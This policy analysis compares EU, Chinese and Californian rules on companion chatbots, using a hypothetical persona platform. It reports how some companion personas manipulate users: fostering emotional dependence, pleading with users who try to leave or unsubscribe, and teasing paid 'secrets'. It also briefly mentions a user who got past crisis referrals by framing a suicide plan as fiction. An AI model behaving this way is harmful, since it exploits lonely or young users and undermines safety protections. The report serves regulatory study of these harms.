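In May 2026 the European Commission decided to monitor companion chatbots rather than add them to the AI Act's high-risk list. That month Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, called the AI Act's safeguards "feeble". The Commission has since proposed two laws that would fill part of the gap. The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September, deals with how chatbots form relationships with minors. The Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November and covers how businesses steer consumers of any age.

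### Which chatbots and users the KIDS Act would cover

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* ("EU Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy") covers social networks, video-sharing services, online games, app stores and two kinds of chatbot, "AI companions" and "general conversational chatbots". In *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, an overview from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, Dreyer explains that the proposal creates new definitions for both kinds of chatbot but takes most of its other definitions from the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large platforms. The rules would apply to any company whose service people in the EU can use, wherever the company is based.

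In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) finds the boundary between companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants hard to predict, but points out that the same duties apply to both. An operator would therefore gain little by arguing about which kind it runs, and a teenager who confides in a general-purpose assistant every night could have the same protection as one who uses Replika. The burden of such broad rules falls on businesses that never set out to attract children. In Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock warns that they too could face new obligations.

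The proposal exempts non-profit encyclopaedias, educational and scientific repositories, open-source platforms and public authorities' services. The open-source exemption is probably meant for sites where programmers share code, so an open-weight base model alone would not qualify the example platform.

Under California's SB 243 as enacted, an operator owes minors extra protection only if it knows they are minors. By contrast, the KIDS Act's design duties apply by default unless age assurance has established that the user is over 18, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026). A 15-year-old who claims to be 19 would get the same protection as one who gives their real age. But adults who talk to a persona every evening would have to prove their age or accept a companion designed for children, which would not remember them the next day. Digital-rights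 groups have long objected to age checks because they take away adults' anonymity on lawful services.

### Age limits

The proposal would generally bar children under 13 from having social media accounts, allow 13- and 14-year-olds a limited account that a parent supervises, and let older teenagers open their own. It sets no minimum age for chatbots, but Article 14 would require providers to give parents tools to enable and control access by children under 13 (Galissaire, 2026, *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*).

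Galissaire doubts that parents are well placed to do this. In June 2026, YouGov surveyed 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI tools at least weekly, but parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support in guiding their children's use. A chatbot that stays locked until a parent unlocks it would protect even a child whose parents know nothing about it, but only if the provider can tell that the child is under 13. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds surveyed, 16% regularly used AI companions, most of which officially exclude children their age.

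The example platform might also face the social-media limits. The Digital Markets Act defines a social network roughly as a platform where users connect, communicate and share content with one another. The example platform's members publish personas for each other, and if they can also exchange messages, the operator would struggle to argue that the platform is not a social network. The age limits apply only to services with risky features, such as recommendations based on profiling, but Dreyer thinks every large platform has at least one. Small companies get no exception. If the limits applied, a 13-year-old would need an account set up by a parent and could use the platform for at most an hour a day. An app with a single private companion would have no such limit, although the child might become more attached to it.

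### What Article 14 would require

Article 14 contains the main duties for chatbots that minors can use. The table summarises the duties that Roeingh and Galissaire describe and applies them to the example platform.

| Duty | Effect on the example platform |
|---|---|
| Avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" | Dr Mira could comfort a 15-year-old but probably could not say that she suffers when he is away |
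| Do not reuse a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it | The lasting memory would be off for minors and for anyone whose age the operator had not established |
| Assess risks before release | The operator would have to look for harms such as praise for fasting before launch |
| Monitor risks after release, unless the company is micro or small | The operator might be exempt |
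| Do not activate or prominently display a chatbot automatically inside a social network, video-sharing service or game | The duty would matter if a game company built the personas into its product |
| Let parents enable and control access for under-13s | The operator could keep its minimum age of 13 or admit younger children with parental controls |

The display rule may affect many children. In the French survey, 23% of 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI built into social media, such as Snapchat's My AI, a larger share than used companion apps. Companies could not encourage minors to use such a chatbot and would have to make opting out easy. However, the proposal does not count messaging services as social networks, so a company could apparently still put a companion at the top of a teenager's list of chats, although the companion itself would have to comply with Article 14.

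The exemption from monitoring also covers more companies than it appears to. EU law usually treats a company as small if it has fewer than 50 employees and either its turnover or its balance sheet is at most €10 million. The example platform's turnover is too high, but with 45 employees and few assets, it could qualify on its balance sheet. It would then have to assess its risks before release but not monitor them afterwards, even though it has 2 million users and dependence takes weeks or months to develop.

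Galissaire explains that the authorities supervising the AI Act would enforce these duties, and their existing powers would extend to cover the new rules. For the example platform, the same national authority that checks whether users know they are talking to AI would be responsible. Data-protection authorities would remain responsible for personal data, so two regulators could examine the same memory feature.

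Each company would write its own pre-release assessment, so the assessment's quality would depend on the company. The Future of Life Institute, in its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, welcomes the decision to put companion and general chatbots in one framework but wants the protections to be clearly defined and independently verified. Independent testing would be particularly useful on character platforms, where the operator has a commercial reason not to examine popular personas too closely.

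### Predicting emotional dependence

When the Commission presented the proposal, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as human friends to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The proposal's text is narrower and allows a chatbot to be warm, and even to simulate a relationship, unless it does so in a way likely to create emotional dependence.

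This is still easier for a regulator to use than the AI Act's ban on manipulation, which requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. The regulator also wouldn't have to show that the chatbot had replaced a child's friends, as it would under the wording that Australia's House of Representatives accepted. But the provider would have to predict an effect that can't be seen in any single message. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. Each message looks kind, but weeks of them might leave the child relying on the chatbot instead of other people.

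Whether a companion chatbot breaks the law depends largely on what "likely" means. Kirk and colleagues estimated that warm chatbots produced one extra case of an addiction-like pattern for every 23 adults over four weeks. That is a risk of about 4% per user, which few people would call likely. But if the example platform had 200,000 users under 18 in the EU and the same rate applied to them, there would be about 8,700 extra cases. An operator would want authorities to consider the risk to a typical child, while a child-safety group would want them to consider the total number of cases. Considering the total makes more sense for a law about product design, because a designer decides for every user at once. However, it would put almost any popular companion at risk of breaking the law, since even a rare effect produces many cases on a large service.

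The effect would be difficult to measure before release because it builds up over weeks and a trial on minors would be hard to justify. A 10-year-old may also react differently from a 17-year-old.

Authorities would probably look for specific behaviours. Roeingh suggests that the grey area begins when a chatbot gets upset at a child for leaving, presents itself as irreplaceable or pulls the child away from other people. A regulator could test for all of these in an afternoon with a simulated teenager, much as De Freitas and colleagues tested farewells. A published list of prohibited behaviours would give operators the certainty that the general wording lacks. The general wording would still be needed, because an operator could follow the list and keep children talking in other ways, such as hinting at a secret when they say goodnight.

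Roeingh also sees a gap in the proposal because Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, although training can make a chatbot so agreeable and empathetic that it feels like a friend. The gap may not matter much for the example platform, since its operator would be responsible for the chatbot's behaviour whatever caused it and could fine-tune the model again. An operator that rents its model might have only instructions and filters to suppress a manner that the developer trained into it.

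### Memory and safety over two days

The restriction on memory is more precise. Article 14(1)(b) would stop a chatbot from using information from a minor's earlier conversations, or analysis of them, in later ones. Roeingh reports that the proposal's explanatory text gives two reasons: lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information, and it can reinforce harmful patterns over time.

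Memory added little to attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The Commission's concern about sensitive information is more convincing because it applies even to a child who feels no attachment.

The proposal exempts memory that is necessary for safety. Suppose a 15-year-old called Leo talks to Dr Mira on Monday evening. He describes a quarrel with his best friend, mentions a song he keeps playing, and then says he has been thinking about suicide. Dr Mira gives him the number of a crisis line. On Tuesday he opens a new chat and writes that he feels calm at last and has given away his guitar.

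Without memory, the model would receive only Tuesday's message and might congratulate him. But after Monday's disclosure, sudden calm and giving away a prized possession can be warning signs. To use the exception, the operator's software would have to detect the disclosure on Monday and save a record of it apart from ordinary memory. On Tuesday, it would add that record to the model's input, with an instruction to ask Leo directly about suicide and offer the crisis line again.

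The song clearly doesn't belong in the record. The quarrel might, because it may explain Leo's distress and help the model reply sensibly. But the quarrel is also the most intimate thing he told Dr Mira. If the persona asks how things are with his friend, it will seem to know him, and the restriction is supposed to remove that kind of continuity.

The operator could avoid this by giving the record to a separate safety program, which could show Leo a notice outside the chat or alert a trained member of staff, without giving the persona any memory. But Leo might ignore a notice and yet answer Dr Mira, so the version that creates less attachment could also be less effective in a crisis.

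Either version depends on recognising the disclosure. The language models that Ren and colleagues tested varied enormously in how readily they flagged harmless conversations. With a strict detector, the operator would keep much of its ordinary memory for safety reasons. A lenient one could miss Leo's disclosure, which could then be deleted by Tuesday.

The exception would work less well for harm that develops slowly. When the 16-year-old girl promised Dr Mira that she would not eat until Sunday, the software might not have treated it as an emergency. In that case, it would have had no record of the promise when she announced three evenings later that she had kept it. To catch such cases, the operator would have to keep analysing everything minors had said, and would therefore accumulate the sensitive information that the Commission is worried about. A record of suicidal thoughts is also health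 data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most personal data, so the operator would need a legal ground for keeping it and a date for deleting it.

Roeingh and Galissaire both describe the restriction as a default, which raises the question of who could change it. If Leo could switch memory on himself, Dr Mira could tell him that she hates forgetting him and ask him to turn it on. If his parents controlled the setting, they would be less open to that appeal, but they would be deciding about conversations they had probably never seen.

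### What the Digital Fairness Act would add for adults

Once Leo proved that he had turned 18, he would lose the protection of Article 14, and the Digital Fairness Act would become more relevant. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Act would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member country, and add nearly 20 new duties. Article 10 would prohibit businesses from designing or running online interfaces in ways "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already has a similar rule, but it usually wouldn't cover an app in which each person talks only to a chatbot, whereas Article 10 would cover any business with an online interface.

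It is less certain to cover what a chatbot writes. EU consumer law has defined an online interface broadly enough to include any software, so it could include the chat in a companion app. But an operator would argue that the interface consists of screens, buttons and settings, and that a persona's words are content.

The answer may depend on how close the words are to a purchase. The tiny X beside a large "subscribe" button, which Rauh and colleagues recorded, is clearly interface design. Nomi's character begged a user not to unsubscribe in conversation, but because the plea concerned a paid service, an authority could also challenge it under the general ban on unfair commercial practices. A persona that hints at a secret when a free user says goodnight isn't selling anything, but the Commission's 2021 guidance on the existing directive treats continuing to use a service as a decision that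 consumer law protects, so the hint could be illegal too. Ordinary affection over a year of conversations would be much harder to challenge because it doesn't distort any particular decision.

The Commission could remove some of this doubt. The proposal lists deceptive designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and Article 10 would let the Commission add to the list without a new law. The Commission could then list emotional pleas aimed at users who are trying to leave. An operator might challenge that addition in court, since EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for Parliament and the Council.

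For adults, the Digital Fairness Act could cover manipulation that the AI Act does not, because its Article 10 does not require significant harm. An authority could act against a manipulative farewell that delays people only briefly. The same test could apply to addictive features such as daily rewards and relationship levels if they manipulate people into staying or spending. The KIDS Act is more explicit about such features on social media and video-sharing services, naming notifications that pull minors back and the threat of losing benefits if they don't return.

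The Digital Fairness Act would also change who counts as vulnerable in consumer law. Its definition refers to age, disability, credulity or "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Grief in the months after a spouse's death might qualify. A regulator could then judge a persona's sales pitch by its effect on recently bereaved people rather than on the average customer. The definition would probably not cover someone whose loneliness had not impaired their judgment.

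The proposal would also require apps that sell items for virtual currency to show the price in real money. Where minors are known to use a product, the currency would be disabled for them until a parent approved it. Businesses could not target advertisements using profiles based on health data, so an operator could not use someone's chats about depression to sell them a subscription. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves it out. An operator could therefore probably still target advertisements at someone whose chats showed that they were lonely but not ill.

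The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for practices that affect consumers across much of the EU. For the example platform, the maximum would be $2.4 million. In coordinated national cases, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or $400,000 if those countries brought in a quarter of the platform's revenue.

### The stage both proposals have reached

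Neither proposal is law, and Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can still rewrite both. Public comment on the KIDS Act closed on 26 November, and the European Commission will summarise the responses for the lawmakers, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. Neither Parliament nor the Council had taken a position on the Digital Fairness Act when it was published. The act would apply 12 months after entering into force, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for a law that would make businesses redesign interfaces across the internet.

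The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. If the KIDS Act takes as long, a 15-year-old who talks to Dr Mira today will be an adult before Article 14 can protect her.

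## China's measures on human-like AI services

China already has a national rule against making users, adults or minors, emotionally dependent on a chatbot, while the EU is debating the KIDS Act. The rule is part of the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, issued the measures in April with four other government bodies.

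The government also wants more companion AI. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* quotes a State Council plan that calls for faster development of such products, and the Measures encourage companionship for older people and care for children. The regulator said it added limits because of harm to minors, threats to information security, dangers to life and health, and ethical problems, as 程 reports in *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026). Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20% of whom said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people. The survey can't show whether chatbots caused that preference.

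### Continuing emotional interaction

Under Article 2, the Measures cover services that meet two conditions, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a complete Japanese translation by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所. The service must imitate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and it must offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research fall outside the Measures only if they involve no such interaction. A homework helper that asks a pupil every evening whether she feels lonely could therefore be covered.

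The measures do not specify how many days or messages make an interaction "continuing". Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, considers that word the key to telling a companion from a tool, according to 南都N视频's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026). In Zhang's example, a work tool would break the rules if it quietly added emotional memory and gradually became a companion.

### What changed from the draft

The regulator published a draft for comment on 27 December 2025 (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025). The final text is stricter about minors and adds fines, but it relaxes several other duties.

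| Subject | Draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with a list of excluded services |
| Stated plan for suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation | The operator must intervene, but can choose how |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives under 18; a guardian's consent for other human-like services under 14 |
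| Older users | No personas imitating their relatives or others close to them | Guidance, warnings and prompt replies to requests for help |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all conversation data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information only |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Under the draft, a 70-year-old widower could not have talked to a persona based on his late wife. The final text allows this, which respects his choice, but a warning offers little protection against a persona that imitates his daughter and asks for money. Operators must also step in when a user faces a major financial loss, which partly addresses that risk.

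For companies, the most important change concerns training data. Geopolitechs explains that Chinese consumer AI products normally train on users' conversations unless the user opts out, and that requiring separate consent would make such data almost impossible to obtain. Operators can now keep training on ordinary chat. But people tell companions about their illnesses and sex lives, so an operator has to either separate out the sensitive passages or ask everyone for consent.

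The draft also let guardians have a minor's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs objected that a 16-year-old whose only confidant was a chatbot could lose years of conversations if a parent emailed to have them deleted. The final Measures omit that power.

### Dependence, manipulation and leaving

Article 8 forbids operators to cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships. English versions join these parts differently. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) uses "and", while Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or". With "and", a regulator would have to show that the user's real relationships had been damaged, which is as hard to prove as the displacement of human relationships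 in Australia's wording. A regulator could avoid this problem by using Article 10, which forbids operators to make dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. An internal document that rewards staff for longer conversations could be enough evidence.

A separate ban covers emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. It would apply more clearly to a persona that begs a user to keep paying than to one that begs the user to stay ten more minutes.

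Under China's measures, when a user asks to stop by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the operator must end the service promptly and may not continue the conversation to hold the user back. A regulator could test this quickly. If "goodnight" counts as a request to leave, a persona that answered it by hinting at a secret would break the rule, and the regulator would not need to prove harm.

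Reminders are a weaker safeguard. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI, repeat this in a pop-up when a user shows signs of dependence, and remind everyone of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Someone who talks to a persona for 30 minutes eight times a day would never see the two-hour reminder.

### Contacting a guardian when life is at risk

Operators must collect each user's age and other necessary details, such as a guardian or emergency contact. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must respond with calming words and encourage them to seek help. If the user's life is clearly in danger, the operator must also intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

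Leo, the 15-year-old, told Dr Mira on Monday that he was thinking about suicide. Under this rule, a parent could have come to his room that evening, before he gave away his guitar. The rule would also put someone who knows him in charge of what happens next, which giving him a crisis-line number would not do. But a teenager who knows about the rule may stop telling the chatbot anything serious, and an adult's emergency contact may be a partner she fears.

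Zhang told 南都N视频 that the hardest part of the Measures is the lack of a standard for when a user's emotions call for human intervention. Intervening too often or too rarely would cause harm. For example, an operator that relied on one of the stricter models Ren and colleagues tested would phone parents about horror stories.

### Minors

Operators may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, a virtual relative or a similar intimate relationship. This ban is simpler to enforce than a test of likely dependence, because an inspector can look for a boyfriend persona without predicting how it will affect a child. However, a 15-year-old could apparently still talk to a virtual friend, and the Character.AI character "Best Friend" responded harmfully in most of the simulated suicide conversations.

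Operators must take effective steps to identify minors and switch them to a minors' mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block particular personas and limit spending.

China's national identity system makes age assurance easier than in Europe or the United States, but children can register with an adult's ID number, as Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out.

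### Assessment, filing and app stores

The oversight procedure has four steps:

1. The operator assesses the service's safety when it launches or adds human-like features, when new technology changes the service substantially, and when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. A risk to national security or the public interest also triggers an assessment.
2. It files the report with the internet regulator of its province.
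3. The provincial regulator reviews the reports every year. It can order an operator that skipped an assessment to do one, and can inspect the company on site.
4. App stores check that an app has completed its assessment and filings, and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

The Measures require operators to write their own report rather than obtain a licence. The app stores' check can still block an app in practice, because an app that no store will list is unlikely to gain users. Operators must separately file their algorithms under rules from 2022.

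The assessment has to cover training data, responses to users in crisis, time spent on the service, users' age groups, complaints, and the protection of minors and older people. Just Security notes that it does not list emotional dependence as a separate item, although preventing it is a main purpose of the Measures. An operator could report average session lengths without finding out how many users had withdrawn from their friends.

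### The example platform in China

Latham & Watkins thinks the Measures are unlikely to reach companies that serve China from abroad, so suppose the example platform's operator sets up a Chinese company and all 2 million of the platform's monthly users are in China. The platform has 20 times the monthly users that trigger an assessment, and it would have needed one at launch regardless of its user numbers.

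The service's 13-year-old users would need a parent's consent to join. Those aged 14 to 17 would not, but the operator would have to remove every romantic and family persona from their version. To do that, it would have to check what users have written, because a persona labelled "mentor" may start acting as a boyfriend within a few messages.

Minors might still be allowed to use Dr Mira, because she is neither a partner nor a relative. But she claims to be a psychotherapist, and a service that involves health care must also follow the health authorities' rules. Her memory could stay on, even for minors, whereas the KIDS Act would require it to be off by default. If the 5 billion tokens of fine-tuning text included conversations about depression, the operator would need separate consent from the people in those conversations.

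The operator could easily afford the fines. It would face a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for refusing to correct a breach or for a serious breach. If a breach endangered someone's life or health and caused harm, the fine would be 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $15,000 to $30,000. The platform earns $30,000 in less than seven hours. These amounts apply only where no other law sets a penalty, so a breach of China's personal-information law could cost more.

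Suspension is a bigger threat to a service than a fine. Authorities can stop a service from registering new users while it corrects a problem, and can order it to stop operating if it refuses or the case is serious. A month offline would cost the example platform about $3.3 million in revenue, more than a hundred times the largest fine. The Measures let the Chinese authorities order a suspension themselves, whereas Ofcom in Britain would have to ask a court to block a service.

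### How companies have responded

The largest companies removed custom personas from their general-purpose assistants but kept the assistants available. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao on 30 June, and ByteDance and Alibaba removed them from Doubao and Qwen on 15 July. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security, though it is unclear how many of them used personas.

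*China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the closures to the Measures. Doubao's own notice mentioned only a product adjustment, but the date makes the connection hard to doubt. In *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (National Business Daily, 2026), Peking University law professor Xue Jun said that companies feared the cost of compliance and could not tell where the limits were. Zhang gave the more practical reason that users had made too many personas for the platforms to check one by one.

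Qwen closed its personas at once, while Doubao gave users until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). OECD's *Chinese AI Companions Shut Down, Users Experience Emotional Distress* (2026) lists the closures as an AI incident. On the social network Rednote, some people mourned personas modelled on dead relatives, and one group of parents was relieved. These posts don't show how many users were badly affected, but they point to a weakness in the Measures, which require operators to announce a closure in advance without setting a minimum notice period. Doubao announced the closure of its personas on 3 July, 12 days before it took effect.

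Many users went to smaller apps, some of which had worse safeguards. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) tested several of them as the Measures took effect and found AI labels in pale grey type that almost disappeared into the background, and popular romantic personas presented as the user's older brother or guardian. After about ten exchanges on Xingye, a message said that the character's files now held "new secrets", which cost 4 yuan to read. Xingye's overseas version, Talkie, was one of the worst performers in De Freitas and colleagues' test of farewells.

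Protection for minors improved more. MoMood began asking adults for a name, an identity number and an emergency contact. Xingye's minor mode requires a guardian's details and closes from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Maoxiang's minor mode offers four personas, three teachers and a homework helper. But Maoxiang says in its privacy policy only that it "may" verify ages, and a minor who never mentions their age could miss the minor mode.

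Other companies are adapting their products to the rules. The robot maker UBTech launched a humanoid companion in June, priced from 119,800 yuan, and told 南都N视频 that the robot is for adults and offers company, "not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner".

### Enforcement so far

Much of the known enforcement began before the Measures applied. In spring 2026, 南都N视频's reporters found that users of several companion apps could skip the youth mode with one tap and that the apps' own personas made sexual remarks. Officials in Hangzhou then had one of the apps, EchoMe, removed from app stores, and it had not returned by 21 July. Shanghai's regulator has removed 14,000 personas and other AI agents that broke its rules. On 6 July, the national regulator announced results from an investigation involving Alibaba, DeepSeek and others, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed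 enforcement results of AI application investigation*.

Five days after the Measures took effect, the regulator publicised a four-month campaign to protect minors online. According to 南都N视频, one target is AI apps whose personas produce suggestive content, and officials will later check whether children can get out of minor modes. People's Daily Online (2026) reports that a separate campaign against AI misuse entered its second stage in September, with harm to minors again among its targets.

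These actions show that Chinese regulators can remove a companion app quickly, although they acted on EchoMe only after a newspaper found the problem. The cases concern sexual content and failed age checks, which are the easiest violations to police because an official can confirm them from a screenshot. The rules on adults' dependence, the most unusual part of the Measures, remain largely untested. Results are uneven even on sexual content. After 15 July, the app Miaowu Xiaoshouji had added identity checks but still offered sexualised personas, including a 16-year-old girl.

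### Privacy, political control and vague terms

An operator has to analyse everything its users say in order to detect despair, dependence or a child posing as an adult. It may also hold their identity numbers and the telephone number of someone close to them. The Measures require it to keep network logs and cooperate with inspections, so officials could obtain some of this information. However, the regulator removed one of the draft's most intrusive provisions, which would have required operators to report users with serious safety problems to the authorities.

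Users can also copy or delete their conversations, and operators need their explicit consent to pass conversations to another company, unless a law provides otherwise. A company like Character.AI operating in China would therefore have trouble including adults' chat histories in a bankruptcy sale. But the Measures require operators to respect privacy while watching for danger, without explaining how to do both. In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), the Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan writes that regulators will have to keep working on how to balance users' autonomy with necessary protection.

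The political rules go well beyond protecting users. Article 8 bans content that incites subversion, promotes "historical nihilism" (the official term for challenges to the Communist Party's account of history), violates socialist core values or involves illegal religious activity. Training data must also conform to socialist core values. The regulator cites national security and the public interest as its reasons, according to *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026).

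On a companion service, these bans apply to conversations that people treat as private. If a woman told Dr Mira that police had closed her unregistered church and she missed praying with her friends, the operator would have good reason to make the persona change the subject instead of offering the sympathy she wanted. Another country could, however, adopt the rules on dependence without these bans.

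Vague wording has already led big platforms to withdraw their personas. Xue points out that people disagree about what counts as "emotional", and the platforms avoided the question by withdrawing. A large company can drop personas and keep its assistant, but a small companion app has nothing else to sell, so it has more reason to take the risk. Users of the withdrawn personas end up on these smaller apps.

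The regulator describes its approach as tolerant, cautious and graded by risk. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told Economic Information Daily that the Measures still need supporting standards, which may add detail. More precise rules would not be enough on their own, since the two-hour reminder is clear and still misses many heavy users.

董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, propose a general definition backed by a list of examples, and different duties for companies that provide a service directly and those that provide it indirectly. On the example platform, the second proposal could separate the operator's responsibilities from those of the base model's developer. They want the law to consider users' mental condition as well as their age. At present, a healthy 70-year-old gets special guidance and warnings, while a 35-year-old with severe depression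 gets none until the operator notices that something is wrong.

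## California: SB 243 and Adam's Law

California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, half a year before China's Measures. It requires some notices and a crisis protocol. A second law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, replaces the first law's protections for minors with a much longer set, most of which take effect on 1 July 2027. Both laws use the same definition of a companion chatbot, which covers many products not marketed as companions.

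### The definition, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This excludes button menus and programs that send fixed answers. The law does not define social needs, and the operator need not have intended the chatbot to meet them.

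The last clause is harder to interpret because it says that a chatbot can meet social needs "including by" showing anthropomorphic features and being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. A chatbot that forgets each user after every session is outside the law if these are requirements, but may be covered if they are only examples. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) treats the ability to recall past interactions as necessary. Even on that reading, the law might cover a chatbot with memory switched off if users could reopen an old conversation and continue it.

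The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help; video-game characters that can talk only about the game; and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

| Product | Meets the main definition? | Excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| Example platform | Yes | No |
| General-purpose assistant with memory | Probably | Not if people also use it for company |
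| A bank's customer-service bot | Possibly, if it runs on a language model | Yes, while it is used only for customer service |
| A blacksmith in a fantasy game | Possibly | Only if it cannot discuss anything outside the game |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for legislators, states that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots. Both speak in the first person, use emotional language and can recall earlier chats. The exclusion for productivity tools is little help to their operators because it applies to chatbots used "only" for such purposes.

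The law's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, but this exclusion depends on how it is used. If the bank's bot is built on a modern language model, it could probably console a customer about her divorce, but it is excluded as long as it only discusses her mortgage. The exclusion would be hard to claim if the bank let the bot chat with her every evening. Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243* gives other examples near the boundary, including fitness coaches, savings apps and study helpers that check in on users and encourage them.

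The exclusion covers a video game character, such as a blacksmith, only if the character cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on subjects unrelated to the game. A scripted character easily meets this condition, but one that runs on a language model will talk about almost anything unless the developer prevents it. A game studio therefore has to test its characters or accept that they may count as companion chatbots.

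A law that defined companion chatbots by how they are marketed would cover none of these products. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that a chatbot's purpose does not decide whether it meets California's definition. A company can therefore create a companion chatbot without intending to, for example by adding memory to a writing assistant. That breadth is tolerable under SB 243, whose duties are light, but Adam's Law attaches far heavier duties to the same definition.

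### What SB 243 requires

SB 243 imposes four duties on every operator with users in California:

- **AI notice.** The operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.
- **Crisis protocol.** It must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish the details.
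- **Warning.** It must state that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.
- **Annual report.** From 1 July 2027, it must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it made in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols. The office will publish the data.

For users it knows to be minors, the operator must also provide the break reminders and other protections described at the start of this report. The rule on sexual content covers visual material and directly telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct, so it does not clearly cover written role-play, which is most of what a text companion produces.

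An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users without a crisis protocol, but the law sets no standard for how well the protocol must work. Knox and colleagues mention a user who got around a chatbot's crisis referrals by presenting his suicide plan as a story. Operators must also measure suicidal thoughts using "evidence-based methods," which the law does not define, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

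The annual reports may be hard to interpret. If the example platform reports 20,000 referrals and a rival of the same size reports 200, the first may have more users in distress or may be better at detecting them. Operators do not have to estimate how many disclosures they missed.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, legal fees, and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A family suing under this provision would not have to argue over whether an app is a product, an issue that took up much of the Character.AI case. They would still have to show that the violation caused an injury, and it would be hard to show that a missing notice caused a death.

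An earlier draft of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, would have required regular third-party audits and steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, but the final law includes neither requirement.

### From a veto to Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. It would have prohibited companion chatbots for minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. Newsom said the bill could lead to a total ban. His concern was reasonable. Liao and colleagues tested chatbots in simulated suicidal crises, and every one gave some harmful replies, so an operator would have struggled to show that its chatbot was incapable of giving them.

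Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then worked with OpenAI on a ballot measure to regulate chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that child-safety and civil-society groups criticised both the measure and how it came about. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the measure, and legislators used its framework for a new bill.

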